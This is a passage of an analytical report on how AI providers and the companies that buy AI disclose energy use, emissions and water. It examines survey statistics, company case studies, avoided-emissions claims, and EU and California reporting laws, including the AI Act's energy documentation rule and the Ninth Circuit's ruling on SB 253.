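Amazon would like a common standard first. Its chief sustainability officer, Kara Hurst, told Axios that all companies building data centres should disclose their environmental footprints and that Amazon would "love to see one holistic interoperable standard". Axios confirms that no common standard exists and that no law requires companies to report many of these metrics. A standard would help companies report water use and AI's share of the total, but they hardly need one to count their kilowatt-hours.

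Many investors have also stopped asking for disclosure, and US regulators have retreated, in what Raimonde and Maxwell describe as a climate backlash. Ioannis Ioannou of London Business School told them that the AI companies "should absolutely be disclosing", given the potential scale of their impact.

Masanet thinks the industry would rather talk about the emissions that AI might save elsewhere. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) credits nine of its products with helping users cut 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, more than twice the company's own footprint. These products include Nest thermostats, Google Earth and fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps, so the total is a poor measure of what language models save. Masanet accepts that such savings are possible, but says nobody yet knows whether they will be real or large enough to offset the growth in data centres.

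Gamazaychikov expects no new regulation soon and thinks pressure from business customers, such as consumer brands, will bring more disclosure. His firm advises companies on AI's environmental impact, so he has an interest in that prediction. Still, large buyers can ask for data before they sign a contract, which gives them more leverage than most outsiders have.

### The UN's request

António Guterres launched the AI Environmental Transparency Initiative at London Climate Action Week on 23 June 2026. "It is time to come clean," he said (St. John, 2026, *‘It is time to come clean’*). The initiative asks AI companies to publish the full carbon, water and land footprints of their systems and to commit to running all their data centres on renewable energy by 2030. The idea came from a report by UN University's water institute. The university adds that the published figures should be comparable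 across companies.

The first request goes well beyond what providers currently disclose, especially about land. The land table in Microsoft's fact sheet lists the acres Microsoft has paid to protect, not the acres its data centres and power supply occupy.

The second request is ambiguous because it is unclear from UN University's announcement whether annual matching would be enough. Google, Microsoft and Amazon already run on 100% renewable energy by their own annual accounting. St. John cites IEA figures that renewables supply about 27% of the electricity that data centres use worldwide, while coal supplies about 30%. The role of nuclear power could also be disputed, because Amazon counts it as carbon-free and is investing heavily in it, but it is not renewable.

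Guterres repeated his call in July. Neither UN University's announcement nor the reports by St. John and Axios name a company that had signed up. Amazon came closest with Hurst's general remark, made before the UN's announcement, that all data-centre builders should disclose their footprints. Amazon has also said it will start reporting what share of its operations runs on carbon-free energy, but has given no date.

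## What do companies that use AI report, and how large is the footprint for them?

Companies that buy AI publish even less about its footprint than the providers do. A few large ones describe how they track it, but the best-documented examples do not include a total in tonnes. The footprint is a tiny share of emissions for a firm that uses AI mainly for chat and drafting, but it could reach several per cent for a software company whose developers run coding agents all day.

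### Nearly 3,000 companies, read by a language model

*Responsible AI in practice* (Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, 2026) uses the largest dataset on the subject, covering 2,972 companies in 11 sectors, including 1,279 in Asia, 676 in Europe outside the UK and 600 in North America. The data come from the AI Company Data Initiative, which the foundation, the charitable arm of the information company Thomson Reuters, built with UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency.

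The researchers gave more places in the sample to sectors where AI poses greater risks to workers and human rights, then chose the companies with the highest market value and the most employees. They aimed for about 60% from developed markets and 40% from emerging ones. The results therefore describe large companies, and smaller firms probably disclose less.

The researchers collected each company's annual and sustainability reports, policies and web pages, and used a language model to fill in the survey for the company from these documents. They told the model to record an answer only where a document stated it explicitly, and they coded anything incomplete or ambiguous as "insufficient information". Analysts spot-checked at least 10% of the sample. Companies could also correct or add to their entries, and the researchers thank 14 that took an active part in the first year.

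On this evidence, 72% of the companies report no impact assessment of any kind for AI, and 11% report an environmental one. The project's best-known claim, however, is that 97% of companies fail to consider the environmental impact of their AI.

### Where the 97% comes from

The 97% comes from an earlier analysis of about 1,000 companies in 13 sectors, which the foundation released in November 2025. Fowler (2026), in *New data reveals AI governance gap between policy and practice*, wrote that 97% of companies had failed to consider impacts such as energy use and carbon when deciding to deploy AI. Katie Fowler is the foundation's director of responsible business, so this is close to a first-hand account, but she doesn't specify which companies the percentage covers.

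Context's *In Data*, on the foundation's own news site, gives the 97% as a share of all the companies sampled. *The 97% Problem*, a personal blog post, gives it as a share of only those with an AI strategy or policy. The same confusion affects the finding that 68% did not consider AI's social impact, which Context reports as a share of all firms and Fowler as a share of those with AI strategies. Since 48% of the sample had a strategy, about 30 companies considered the environment if the 97% applies to the whole sample, and about 14 if it applies only to companies with a strategy.

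The 2026 report also misstates a denominator. Its 11% for environmental assessments is a share of all companies, or about 327 companies, but its page of key statistics introduces the figure with the words "Of the companies that do", meaning the 836 companies that reported some kind of assessment. That reading would give only about 92 companies. It cannot be right, because the shares for the five named types of assessment (data protection, privacy, environmental, human rights and ethical) add up to only about 55%, so almost half of the 836 would have reported none of the five. A later page correctly states that about eight in nine of all companies do not report an environmental assessment.

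Even 327 may be too many. The survey question, as printed in the report, is whether a company has a process for conducting environmental impact assessments, and it doesn't mention AI. Mining, energy and utility companies routinely carry out such assessments before they build anything, and almost a third of the sample comes from the materials, energy and utilities sectors. A language model reading their reports could have counted an assessment of a mine or a power line. However, the report describes environmental disclosure as strongest in technology, communications and finance, with energy and materials behind, which is evidence against such miscounting.

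The 97% and the 11% also measure different things, so the change from one to the other does not show that companies improved within a few months. Neither figure is the share of companies that have calculated their AI's emissions, which is a narrower task than an impact assessment.

### What a company's silence can show

The Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO state that a lack of public disclosure does not prove that a company has taken no action. Later summaries have left out this caution. For example, 72% of companies report no AI impact assessment, but Thomson Reuters wrote that 72% "conduct no AI impact assessments".

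A company may have estimated its AI emissions and left them out of its report because it judged them too small to mention. The dataset would record that company the same way as one that never made an estimate. In both cases, investors and customers have nothing to check.

A survey of executives can reveal work that companies don't publish. *Developing sustainable Gen AI*, published in early 2025 by the research institute of Capgemini, a consultancy that sells sustainability advice, found that only 12% of executives confirmed that their organisation measured the footprint of its generative AI. It also found that 20% placed that footprint among the top five factors when choosing or building a model. Since 88% did not confirm any measurement even when asked directly, most companies that published no footprint at that time probably had not measured one. The survey is now almost two years old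 and predates the token-based methods for corporate accounts that four organisations published in 2026.

The organisations that did measure expected generative AI's share of their emissions to rise from 2.6% to 4.8%. Those shares are hard to reconcile with bottom-up estimates. The measurable AI services used by Llopis-Garcia's 200-person firm emitted 8.5 kg of CO2e. If that were 2.6% of the firm's emissions, the whole firm would emit only 327 kg a year, or 1.6 kg per employee, which is less than burning one litre of petrol emits.

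His team of fifty developers, at 2.1 to 8.3 tonnes, fits the 2.6% better. If those emissions were 2.6% of the company's total, the total would be 81 to 319 tonnes a year, which is plausible for a software firm of that size. But coding agents were rare when Capgemini ran its survey. The 2.6% more likely came from companies that trained or ran their own models, or that used spend-based factors, which give much higher results. The few companies already measuring were also probably heavy users, which may have raised the figure.

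### What four companies describe

The 2026 report includes case studies of companies that answered the survey's question on reducing AI's environmental impact. Most of the information comes from the companies, and according to the report, nobody has comprehensively verified it.

| Company | What it tracks or publishes | Emissions figure for its AI use |
|---|---|---|
| BASF (chemicals, Germany) | Energy and CO2 of internal AI use, through its cloud subscriptions | "Negligible", no number |
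| Telefónica (telecoms, Spain) | CO2 footprint of individual AI systems, with its own tool, Kiri | None given |
| TELUS (telecoms, Canada) | Efficiency of its AI data centre in Quebec | None given |
| Gruppo TIM (telecoms, Italy) | Efficiency of its network and infrastructure relative to data traffic | None given |

BASF comes closest to what a user company needs. It continuously monitors the energy and emissions of its internal AI use and has concluded that both are negligible next to its total electricity use and carbon footprint. This is very likely true, since its chemical plants burn and process fossil fuels on a huge scale, but it is impossible to check without a published figure. A method that relies on cloud subscriptions covers only the usage shown on cloud dashboards, so it would miss assistants that BASF buys directly from a model company and AI features inside other software.

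Telefónica's tool, Kiri, measures the carbon footprint of AI systems and is available to the employees responsible for each system, so that they can reduce its footprint. A team could use such a tool to compare two versions of a customer-service assistant before launch, which an annual total would not allow. Telefónica also checks environmental risks through the system it uses to govern AI.

TELUS runs its own AI data centre and reports more figures than the other companies, but they measure the building's efficiency rather than the footprint of the AI it runs there. The site in Rimouski has a PUE of 1.15 and uses 0.23 litres of water per kilowatt-hour, compared with an industry average that TELUS puts at 1.8 litres. TELUS claims annual savings of 10.6 million kilowatt-hours and 17 million litres of water.

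Those two savings are hard to reconcile. Saving 17 million litres of water at 1.57 litres per kilowatt-hour would take about 10.8 million kilowatt-hours of computing. To save 10.6 million kilowatt-hours of overhead on the same computing, the comparison site would need a PUE of about 2.1. But TELUS also states that its overhead is a third of the industry average, which implies an average PUE of 1.45. The company probably used different baselines for electricity and water.

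The carbon saving is small because Quebec's electricity is almost entirely hydropower. TELUS equates its saving of 10.6 million kilowatt-hours to 329 tons of emissions, or about 31 g per kilowatt-hour. Saving the same amount of electricity on a grid with the world-average carbon intensity would avoid about 15 times as much.

Gruppo TIM's measures, such as buying renewable power and improving cooling, apply to its whole network. They may well reduce the footprint of its AI, but a reader cannot tell by how much.

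The report's checklist for investors would not fill these gaps. It suggests asking companies which measures reduce the energy use of the AI they develop or deploy, and all four companies could answer that fully without disclosing any emissions figures.

### Does AI deserve its own line?

Information is *material* if leaving it out could change the decisions of someone who relies on the report. Auditors of emissions inventories often use 5% of the total as a rule of thumb for a material error. Emissions from AI are material only if they make up a significant share of a company's total, and that share depends as much on the company's other emissions as on its AI use.

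The case against a separate line for AI is strong for ordinary office use. An employee who sends 30 chat messages a month causes between 30 and 114 g of CO2e a year on Llopis-Garcia's figures. A hypothetical 200-person firm might emit 400 tonnes a year, an ordinary two tonnes per employee. Llopis-Garcia's 8.5 kg would be about 0.002% of that. Even if the true value were a hundred times higher, the firm would do better to spend its time on flights, heating and other purchases. A separate line would also make the estimate look more precise than it is, since it can change severalfold when a model moves to another size class.

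Coding agents have a much larger footprint than chat because they use many more tokens. Each developer in Llopis-Garcia's example causes 42 to 166 kg of emissions a year, about 1,400 times as much as the chat user. If fifty employees of the firm that emits 400 tonnes a year worked this way, their AI use would add 0.5% to 2% to its emissions.

It could add much more if re-reading stored text takes as much energy as Vartziotis and colleagues estimate. For one engineer's sessions over ten weeks, EcoLogits gave about 10 kWh and their own model gave 250 kWh. Extended to a year and to fifty engineers on the world-average grid, those totals become roughly 1.3 and 31 tonnes, or 0.3% and 8% of the firm's original 400 tonnes. Only the higher figure exceeds the auditors' rule of thumb, so current methods cannot establish whether AI is material for this firm.

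The same uncertainty does not matter for a chemicals group that emits 10 million tonnes a year. At 166 kg each, it would take about three million developers to reach 5% of that total. BASF can reasonably call its AI use negligible, but a bank or software company with the same use might not be able to.

Those who want every company to make an estimate are right that a company cannot know its AI footprint is immaterial until it has made one, but the first estimate can be crude. With the spend-based factor that Llopis-Garcia uses, one euro spent in 2025 causes about 0.096 kg of emissions, so the 400-tonne firm would have to spend about €208,000 a year on AI to reach 5%. A firm that spends €5,000 on chat licences can stop at this estimate and record the result.

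The spend-based check works less well for agents. Fifty developers at $150 to $250 each a month cost $90,000 to $150,000 a year. Applying Watershed's factor to that spending gives 12 to 20 tonnes, well below the 31 tonnes in the highest token-based estimate. A company with many coding agents should calculate from its token counts, using both low and high values for cached text. If the high result could be material, the company has a good reason to report AI separately and ask its supplier for better data.

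Growth in use is another reason to repeat the calculation every year. A company that uses only chat can become a heavy user within months if it gives its staff agents, and the previous year's estimate would not reflect the change. For most companies, one sentence giving the estimate, the method and the year is enough, without a separate line in the published inventory. BASF could easily add such a sentence to its "negligible" assessment.

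### Can AI's savings cancel its footprint?

Companies that sell AI often argue that it prevents more emissions than it causes. *Avoided emissions* are the difference between what happened and what would have happened otherwise:

avoided emissions = emissions in the baseline − emissions with the AI system

Nobody can observe the baseline, so it has to be assumed. Suppose a haulage company's lorries emit 1,000 tonnes a year, and 950 tonnes after it starts planning routes with AI. If nothing else would have changed, the AI avoided 50 tonnes, minus its own footprint. If ordinary route-planning software would have saved 30 tonnes anyway, the AI avoided only 20 tonnes, minus the same footprint.

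The Greenhouse Gas Protocol requires companies to report such claims separately from Scopes 1, 2 and 3. An inventory records emissions that occurred, so the haulage company's Scope 1 already reflects the saving by showing 950 tonnes instead of 1,000. Subtracting the 50 tonnes again would count them twice. The AI provider has even less reason to subtract them from its own total, since its inventory never included the lorries. The software vendor and the haulage company could also claim the same 50 tonnes, and the formula doesn't determine who should get the credit.

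For office work, the emissions savings from AI are often hypothetical. A chat message causes about 0.08 to 0.32 g of CO2e, and a laptop that draws 30 watts causes about 0.24 g per minute on the world-average grid. A message that saves a minute of work could therefore offset its own emissions, but only if the employee switches the laptop off a minute earlier. If the employee spends that minute on the next task, the laptop uses as much electricity as before.

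The evidence for larger savings mostly concerns other kinds of AI. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) examined the most prominent claims about AI's climate benefits. Most were about "traditional" AI, meaning narrower machine-learning tools for tasks such as classifying images, and not the generative tools behind most of the growth in data centres. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited no evidence. Joshi found no case in which a consumer generative system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot had led to a substantial and verifiable cut in emissions.

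The work is a campaign report with a clear position, and its failure to find an example does not prove that none exists. But its distinction between types of AI is useful to any company that wants to make such a claim. BASF, for instance, uses machine-learning models trained on historical and simulated data to run its plants more efficiently. Any energy this saves is a benefit of those models and does not justify ignoring the footprint of the company's chat assistants, which would exist even without the plant models.

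### When savings lead to more use

Savings can also shrink because of the *rebound effect*, in which people do more of an activity when it becomes cheaper or faster. If a company halves the energy needed to produce a report and then produces two and a half times as many, the energy it uses for reports rises by 25%. The effect can also be indirect, as when the company spends the money it saved on something else that causes emissions.

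The IEA reports that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew by 50% in 2025. Efficiency gains have therefore not been enough to reduce the total. A rebound would produce this pattern, but the pattern alone does not prove one, because demand might have grown without the efficiency gains, and people now give models much heavier tasks.

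*AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) estimates AI's effect on emissions across the whole economy by adding it to DICE, an established model that links economic growth to emissions and warming. In a scenario where AI affects the economy much as earlier information technology did and climate policy stays weak, annual emissions in 2100 reach 76.2 billion tonnes of CO2, 23% more than the 61.8 billion without AI.

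The researchers ran 2,000 simulations with different assumptions about how far AI helps people adapt to warming, how quickly its carbon intensity falls and how its immediate applications affect emissions. They concluded that AI adds to emissions on balance unless climate policy becomes stricter. Their projection for 2100 depends heavily on how the model represents AI, and they deliberately left out the details of how companies produce and use it. The main point for companies that use AI is that efficiency gains inside one firm do not automatically lower emissions across the economy.

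### AI that helps produce more oil and gas

AI can also increase emissions through the work it makes easier. In interviews for *Expert Assessment* (2025), one expert described oil and gas companies using AI in every stage of their business, including to raise production. In another example from the interviews, India's Oil and Natural Gas Corporation used AI to look for reserves and drilled at the three locations the AI identified. All three wells were productive, but three are too few to show how much better AI is than geologists using older software.

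*Counting own goals* (2026) makes a rough calculation for a single plant. It divides an oil company's yearly emissions, 32.2 million tonnes, by a financial total to get 11.7 tonnes of CO2e per €1,000, then multiplies that by the savings digital technology might bring. The result is 0.58 to 3.5 million tonnes of additional emissions a year, which implies savings of about €50 million to €300 million.

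This assumes that each euro saved causes as much pollution as the company's average euro, which probably makes the result too high. At the top of the range, one plant would add 11% to the entire company's emissions. According to the study, its main method, which follows spending between industries, does not show that buying digital products causes more fossil fuel production.

Another 2026 study estimated that AI adds 0.47 to 1.8 billion tonnes of emissions a year worldwide through fossil fuel production. Even the low estimate is about twice the emissions from the electricity used by all the world's data centres in 2025, which were about 0.22 billion tonnes at the world-average grid intensity.

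Like estimates of avoided emissions, such an estimate depends on uncertain assumptions about what would have happened without AI. Some of the additional oil would replace oil that another producer would have sold, and conventional software might have achieved some of the gains. The fourfold range reflects how much the result depends on those assumptions. Much of this AI is also specialised for analysing geological data and running equipment, so a company that buys a writing assistant has no reason to add a share of these emissions to its inventory. They already belong in the accounts of the companies that produce, sell and burn the fuel.

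The emissions that result from how customers use AI matter for claims about its net effect on the climate. A provider that credits its products with the emissions customers avoid should use the same method to count the emissions added when customers use those products to extract more oil and gas.

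## What does the law require companies to report?

Neither EU nor California law requires a company to report the footprint of the AI it buys as a separate figure. The EU comes closest by requiring its largest companies to disclose emissions from purchased cloud and data-centre services in their climate reports. Other EU rules apply to data-centre operators and model developers, but most of what they report goes to authorities. California planned to require large companies to report all their value-chain emissions from 2027, but a federal appeals court blocked that requirement in November 2026.

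| Law | Who reports | What they report | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU sustainability reporting directive | Companies with over 1,000 employees and over €450 million turnover | Scopes 1 and 2, and each significant Scope 3 category | The public | Financial year 2027, published in 2028 |
| EU Energy Efficiency Directive | Data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment | Energy, water, waste heat, renewable power | A European database | Yearly since 2024 |
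| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose AI models | Energy consumption of the model | EU and national authorities, on request | Since August 2025 |
| California SB 253 | US companies with over $1 billion revenue that do business in the state | Scopes 1 and 2 | California Air Resources Board | Since 10 November 2026 |

### Which companies the EU directive covers

The Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive requires companies to publish a sustainability statement in their management report. In early 2026 the EU narrowed the directive through amendments known as Omnibus I. For financial years starting in 2027 onwards, a company must have more than 1,000 employees on average and more than €450 million in net turnover to be covered, according to Accountancy Europe (2026). The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus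 I)* says the rules also apply to non-EU companies with more than €450 million of turnover in the EU, and to their EU subsidiaries and branches with more than €200 million.

Some companies with more than 500 employees, such as listed firms and banks, were already reporting under the older rules. Those with up to 1,000 employees will no longer have to report from 2027, and member states may also exempt companies below the new thresholds for 2025 and 2026. Llopis-Garcia's 200-person firm would never have to report. His fifty developers' LLM use would fall under the rules only if they worked for a much larger company.

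The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) set out what companies required to report under the directive must include in their statements. The EU revised these standards in Delegated Regulation 2026/1563. Forvis Mazars' *Navigating the revised ESRS* gives 10 November 2026 as the date the revised standards entered into force, with the first compulsory statements under them due in 2028 for the 2027 financial year. Companies that already report may use the revised standards a year early, and must state which version they applied.

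The revision removed about 60% of the compulsory data points, according to Forvis Mazars. Scope 3 reporting by category remains.

### Where bought AI fits in the EU climate standard

The climate standard is called E1, and the text is available from EFRAG, the body that advises the Commission on reporting standards. A company for which climate change is a material topic works through Scope 3 as EFRAG's *ESRS E1* (2026) sets out:

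1. Screen all fifteen categories, using estimates.
2. Pick the significant ones by size and by other criteria, such as spending, influence over the supplier and the views of stakeholders.
3. Report the emissions of each significant category and their total.
4. Update those categories every year, and the full Scope 3 inventory at least every three years.
5. "If applicable", show purchased cloud computing and data-centre services as a subset of Category 1.

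The fifth step is the legal basis for reporting on purchased AI, but it is loose because the standard sets no threshold for "if applicable". A company could apply the words to any cloud purchase, or only to one large enough to matter. Access to a model through a programming interface fits the description of a cloud service quite well, but an accounting package with an AI feature fits less clearly, and two companies could reasonably treat it differently.

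A company that fills in the line still does not show its AI use separately, because the line also covers ordinary hosting, storage and databases. On Llopis-Garcia's figures, 2,000 employees sending 30 chat messages a month would add less than a quarter of a tonne a year, while 500 developers using coding agents would add 21 to 83 tonnes. A reader could notice the larger amount in the total but could not tell that it came from AI.

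A company may want to publish its AI estimate even if it is immaterial. However, the memorandum introducing the revised standards, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) .../... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026), says that companies "shall not" report immaterial information except in certain defined circumstances. A company with a tiny estimate should therefore check those exceptions before including it in its sustainability statement, or publish it elsewhere.

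E1 also requires a company to report its energy consumption in megawatt-hours, but only for its own operations. Llopis-Garcia's factors put the electricity for the fifty developers' tokens at about 2.9 megawatt-hours a year on a mid-size model and 10.9 on a frontier one. That electricity would count towards the company's reported energy use and Scope 2 emissions if it ran the model on its own servers. If it buys the same tokens from a provider, its reported energy use is lower, although the computing still takes place.

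The standard is stricter about claims that AI reduces emissions. It requires companies to state their emissions reduction targets without deducting avoided emissions, so a firm cannot meet a target by counting emissions its AI product may have helped a customer avoid.

The cloud line in E1 covers only greenhouse gases, and water has its own standard, E3. A company can therefore report the emissions of its cloud services in full under E1 without reporting their water use there.

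### What EU data centres report

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, applies to data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment. About 50 of the eight-accelerator servers that Jegham and colleagues assumed, each drawing up to 10.2 kilowatts, would reach that threshold. A business user with a large AI installation of its own could therefore have to report as an operator.

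Under a 2024 regulation, data centre operators enter figures for each site in a European database. The first were due in September 2024, and the annual deadline is now 15 May. The figures include total electricity, the electricity used by computing equipment, water taken in, waste heat reused and renewable energy. The electricity and water figures can be used to calculate each site's PUE and WUE, for which analysts of closed models usually have to use company averages.

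Buyers learn little from this database, however. It publishes totals for countries and for the EU, while the regulation treats figures for individual sites as confidential. Under the directive, operators should also publish information about their sites, except trade secrets. Each report covers a whole building, so it does not separate a language model from the video streaming or payroll software running there.

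### The energy figure in the AI Act

The AI Act is the only one of these laws that requires information about individual models. Article 53 requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which include large language models, to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the model's energy consumption, which developers may estimate from the computing resources used if they don't know the figure. White & Case's *Energy efficiency requirements under the EU AI Act* notes that this duty falls on the developer, not on businesses that merely use the model.

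The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but for models already on the market by then it applies from 2 August 2027. According to Llopis-Garcia, amendments to the Act in July 2026 did not change Article 53, Annex XI or these dates.

Most developers that want a ready-made way to comply can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code whose transparency chapter implements these duties. Its standard *Model Documentation Form* marks who may see each item. Companies that build the model into their own products receive their items without asking. The AI Office (the Commission's AI regulator) and national authorities receive theirs only after a request that states its legal basis and purpose.

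Energy use is among the items documented for authorities, so Article 53 gives customers no right to the figure, even if their supplier has already recorded it.

### Does the AI Act's figure include inference?

Annex XI refers to the "energy consumption of the model" without saying whether that means training, inference or both. Llopis-Garcia reads it as mainly about training and development. The item is in a list about how the developer made the model, straight after training time and training computation. The permission to estimate energy use from computing resources also fits training better, because a developer knows how much computing a finished training run took, whereas inference continues for as long as customers use the model.

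He also gives two arguments against his own reading. The wording has no qualifier, and in Annex XIII of the Act the legislators specified training when they meant only training. He concludes that the Act does not settle the question. Official and professional summaries do not settle it either. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, only repeats in *Energy and resource efficiency* that the documentation covers the models' energy consumption.

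On the Code's form, providers report the energy used in training. For inference, they report the amount of computation on a benchmark task instead, because the energy also depends on the hardware and how the provider runs the model. The Green Software Foundation, an industry group that promotes lower-carbon software, describes the form as covering inference energy "where applicable", which overstates what the form covers.

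A computation figure would still be useful to outsiders. Epoch AI had to guess how many operations GPT-4o performs for each token before it could estimate the energy of a query. A published benchmark would replace that guess, but outsiders would still have to guess how efficiently the chips run, which is equally important.

The Code's second weakness is that, according to the Green Software Foundation, a developer can leave out the energy figure if it lacks critical information from its computing or hardware supplier. A Member of the European Parliament complained that this seems to exempt developers from something the Act requires. The European Ombudswoman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, then asked the Commission for more clarity (European Ombudsman, *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*).

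The complaint looks justified. Developers that rent their computing could use the exemption most easily, and OpenAI and Anthropic both depend heavily on other firms' data centres. Yet a customer that rents thousands of accelerators for months knows how many it rented and for how long. It could multiply the number of chips by the hours rented and the chips' rated power to get a rough estimate, which the Act allows.

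The Commission can specify how developers should measure energy, and Nemko, a testing and certification company, reports that the Commission has held a consultation on this. A precise rule could end the argument about inference, but it would do little for buyers unless the EU also changed who receives the energy figure.

### California's first emissions reports

California's SB 253, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023, covers US companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state. The threshold applies to total revenue, although Marketplace describes it as a billion dollars of business in California, which would be a much narrower test. The law covers private companies as well as listed ones, so it reaches model developers that have not gone public.

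Marketplace estimates the number of companies at about 2,500, while the court's opinion gives about 1,971, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

The first reports, on Scopes 1 and 2, were due on 10 November 2026. Scope 3 reports were to follow in 2027. A companion law, SB 261, would have required companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish their climate-related financial risks. The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued to stop both laws, arguing among other things that they violate the First Amendment by forcing companies to speak.

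On 9 November, the day before the deadline, the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled on whether to block the laws while the case continues. It let the Scope 1 and 2 reports go ahead and found that the Scope 3 requirement and all of SB 261 were probably unconstitutional. The ruling is preliminary. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on which claims are likely to succeed. Marketplace reported that the court had decided the Scope 3 reports "are illegal", which overstates the ruling.

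### Why Scope 3 failed and Scopes 1 and 2 survived

The outcome depended on what kind of speech each report is. US courts let the state require factual statements connected with commerce if the rule directly serves a substantial public interest. When the state compels other kinds of speech, they apply a much harder test, *strict scrutiny*, which requires the rule to serve a compelling interest and burden speech no more than necessary.

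The Scope 1 and 2 reporting rules passed the easier test because they require companies to state facts about their own operations that bear on investment. The court compared these reports to "product warnings in capital markets". According to WilmerHale, the court also accepted studies finding that mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting reduced emissions by about 7% to 8%.

Scope 3 reports describe what other companies do, so the court applied the stricter test. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains why the requirement failed. Companies would have to collect data from suppliers or use estimates based on industry averages, and the court thought neither accurate enough to justify the burden. It also considered the link to investors' decisions too weak. The state had offered no evidence that Scope 3 reporting reduces emissions, and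 the court saw less burdensome alternatives, such as voluntary reporting or state estimates.

The point about accuracy is fair for purchased AI. A spend-based estimate can be 12 times one based on physical data for the same purchase, and Llopis-Garcia found that no major provider publishes figures for inference energy per token. But the alternatives are weak. Current voluntary reporting has not produced those figures, and a state agency estimating the emissions itself would need the same data from the same providers.

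### What the ruling means for bought AI

Emissions from purchased AI fall under Scope 3, Category 1, so SB 253 does not currently require the buyer to calculate them. The law does cover the electricity a company uses to run a model on its own servers. If the company moves that work to an outside provider, it no longer has to report that electricity. The same is true of energy reporting under the EU standard.

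Without Scope 3 reporting, the same emissions can be missing from more than one company's report. If an employee of a large Californian bank uses ChatGPT on servers that OpenAI rents from Microsoft, the emissions from the electricity are Scope 3 for both the bank and OpenAI. The law requires only Microsoft to report them, as part of its company-wide Scope 2 total.

The Scope 3 rule would not have fixed that by itself, since companies could have used industry averages and reported no separate figure for AI. Its main value would have been indirect, because nearly 2,000 large companies, many of them customers of the same few AI providers, would have needed emissions data for their purchases in the same year. Without the rule, each buyer has to ask providers for the data on its own initiative.

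Large American companies with enough turnover in the EU may still have to report Scope 3 emissions under the European directive, whatever happens to SB 253.

### What could still change

The Ninth Circuit sent back to the district court the question of whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without its Scope 3 provision. WilmerHale calls this the most consequential open question in the case. If the rest cannot stand, the Scope 1 and 2 requirements could fall too, which would remove the first law to require companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic to report any emissions.

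The ruling could still be reversed. The panel was divided, and either side could ask a larger group of the court's judges to rehear the case, generally by around 23 November, or appeal to the Supreme Court. Morrison Foerster says California's legislature may also propose similar legislation in 2027. Until one of these steps succeeds, companies covered by SB 253 must keep reporting Scopes 1 and 2 but can leave out emissions from the AI they buy.

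## What data and research are still missing?

A provider could close most of the gaps in a buyer's calculation by adding a few fields to the buyer's bill. It already knows how many tokens each customer uses and where its servers are, and it can meter their electricity. The table ranks the gaps by their effect on the emissions figure of a company that mainly uses text models. The last two rows are unranked because video has no general factor and water is a separate figure.

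| What is missing | Possible effect on the buyer's figure | Who holds the data | What would close the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per token for each model | 3 to 4 times for one wrong size class, 12 times for two | Model providers | Kilowatt-hours per million tokens, with serving conditions |
| A check of outside estimates against meters | Unknown; published figures are 2.4 to 7.2 times one method's mid-size estimates | Providers, and laboratories with their own servers | A metered test |
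| The region where requests run | About 6 times between the cleanest and dirtiest grids compared | Providers and their cloud hosts | A region field in the bill |
| Token counts for licences and for AI in other software | 4.6 times for the 200-person firm if its staff are heavy users | Providers and software vendors | Tokens by model in the usage export |
| The share of model development | 1.5 to 2.9 times | Model developers | Development energy and lifetime tokens for each model |
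| Energy for images, audio and video | No general factor | Providers and laboratories | Energy per image, per minute of audio or per clip |
| Water by site | None on emissions | Data-centre operators | Yearly water and electricity use for each site |

### Energy per token, and a meter to check it

Llopis-Garcia found no published size or energy figure for any closed commercial model from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI or Amazon. If a provider published a model's kilowatt-hours per million tokens, buyers could stop guessing its size class and making separate assumptions about servers, idle machines and cooling.

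Energy figures need to separate uncached input, cached input and output, mainly because the weight given to cached tokens is still not based on measurement. Energy per output token also rises with the amount of text the model has to take into account, so a figure measured on short prompts understates the energy used for long reasoning.

Disclosures should also describe serving conditions, because many benchmarks miss the batching and steady traffic of a real service, as Oviedo and colleagues point out. A provider could avoid this problem by averaging over a full year of real traffic, including quiet nights and busy afternoons.

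In April 2026 the European Commission opened a consultation on measuring the energy use and emissions of AI models and on a possible label. Llopis-Garcia expects this to produce an energy figure for each model. A buyer would still need to know how many tokens it used and in which region the model ran to convert that figure into emissions.

Researchers have checked some outside estimates against measurements, with fairly good results for open models. Vartziotis and colleagues compared their calculation with another team's measurements for requests of 500 input and 500 output tokens and found errors of about 5% to 27%. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared EcoLogits' estimates with CodeCarbon readings in 31 test runs of four open models. The median measurement was 0.9 times the estimate.

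Both checks are less useful to buyers of closed models than they appear, because the researchers knew the size of every model they tested. The readings also came from software. CodeCarbon uses the power figures that chips report, and *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review of the field, found that most studies measure energy with such software. These tools can be off by up to 40%, so a close match between an estimate and a software reading is only moderate evidence that either is accurate.

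Llopis-Garcia has proposed a better test to a supercomputing centre, which would run one open model on servers with H100 chips, log the tokens of every request, and compare the predicted energy with power readings for the whole server. That would test the largest term in his calculation but would not show how a commercial provider loads its machines. For that, a provider would have to let an independent auditor read its meters and token logs for several models. The auditor could publish the errors without naming the models, which would protect the provider's cost data.

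### The region where requests run

For the 200-person firm, the emissions estimate based on the world-average grid was close to the estimate for the dirtiest region compared. A buyer that uses that average for lack of better data will probably overstate its emissions if the servers are on a clean grid.

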